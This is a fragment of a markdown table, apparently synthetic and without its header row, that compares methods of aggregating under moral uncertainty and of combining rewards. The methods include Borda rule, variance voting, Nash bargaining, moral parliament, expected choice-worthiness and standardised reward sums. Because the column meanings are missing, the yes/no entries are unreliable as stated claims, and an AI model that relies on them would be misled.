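| My Favourite Option | Yes, for the best options | No | No | No | No change |
| Borda rule | Yes | No | No | No | No change |
| Lockhart's equal ranges | Yes | Yes | Set by the range | No | Works as a procedure |
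| Variance voting | Yes | Yes | Set by the variance | No | Works as a procedure |
| Nash bargaining | Yes | Yes | Set by the disagreement point and the options | No | Works as a procedure |
| Nash voting | Yes | Yes | Set by equal budgets | No | Works as a procedure |
| Moral parliament | Yes | Yes, when delegates bargain | Set by votes | No | Works as a procedure |
| Expected choice-worthiness, using a good that theories share | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Works if relations between theories are basic |
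| Expected choice-worthiness, on an absolute scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loses its foundation, but the sums survive if relations between theories are basic |
| Carr's general description | Yes | Yes | Yes, between hypotheses | No | Works if relations between hypotheses are basic |
| Riedener's constructivism | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a result of deliberation | No | No change |
| Interval-weighted summation of well-being | Yes | Yes | Set by benchmarks | Yes, if benchmarks are fixed amounts | Works if it is basic that the benchmarks matter equally |
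| Critical-level utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the critical level | Needs a particular life to define the level |
| Adding raw rewards | Yes | Yes | Set by units and weights | No | No change |
| Standardising each reward, then adding | Yes | Yes | Set by the spread | No | No change |
| Training on ranks | Yes | No | No | No | No change |
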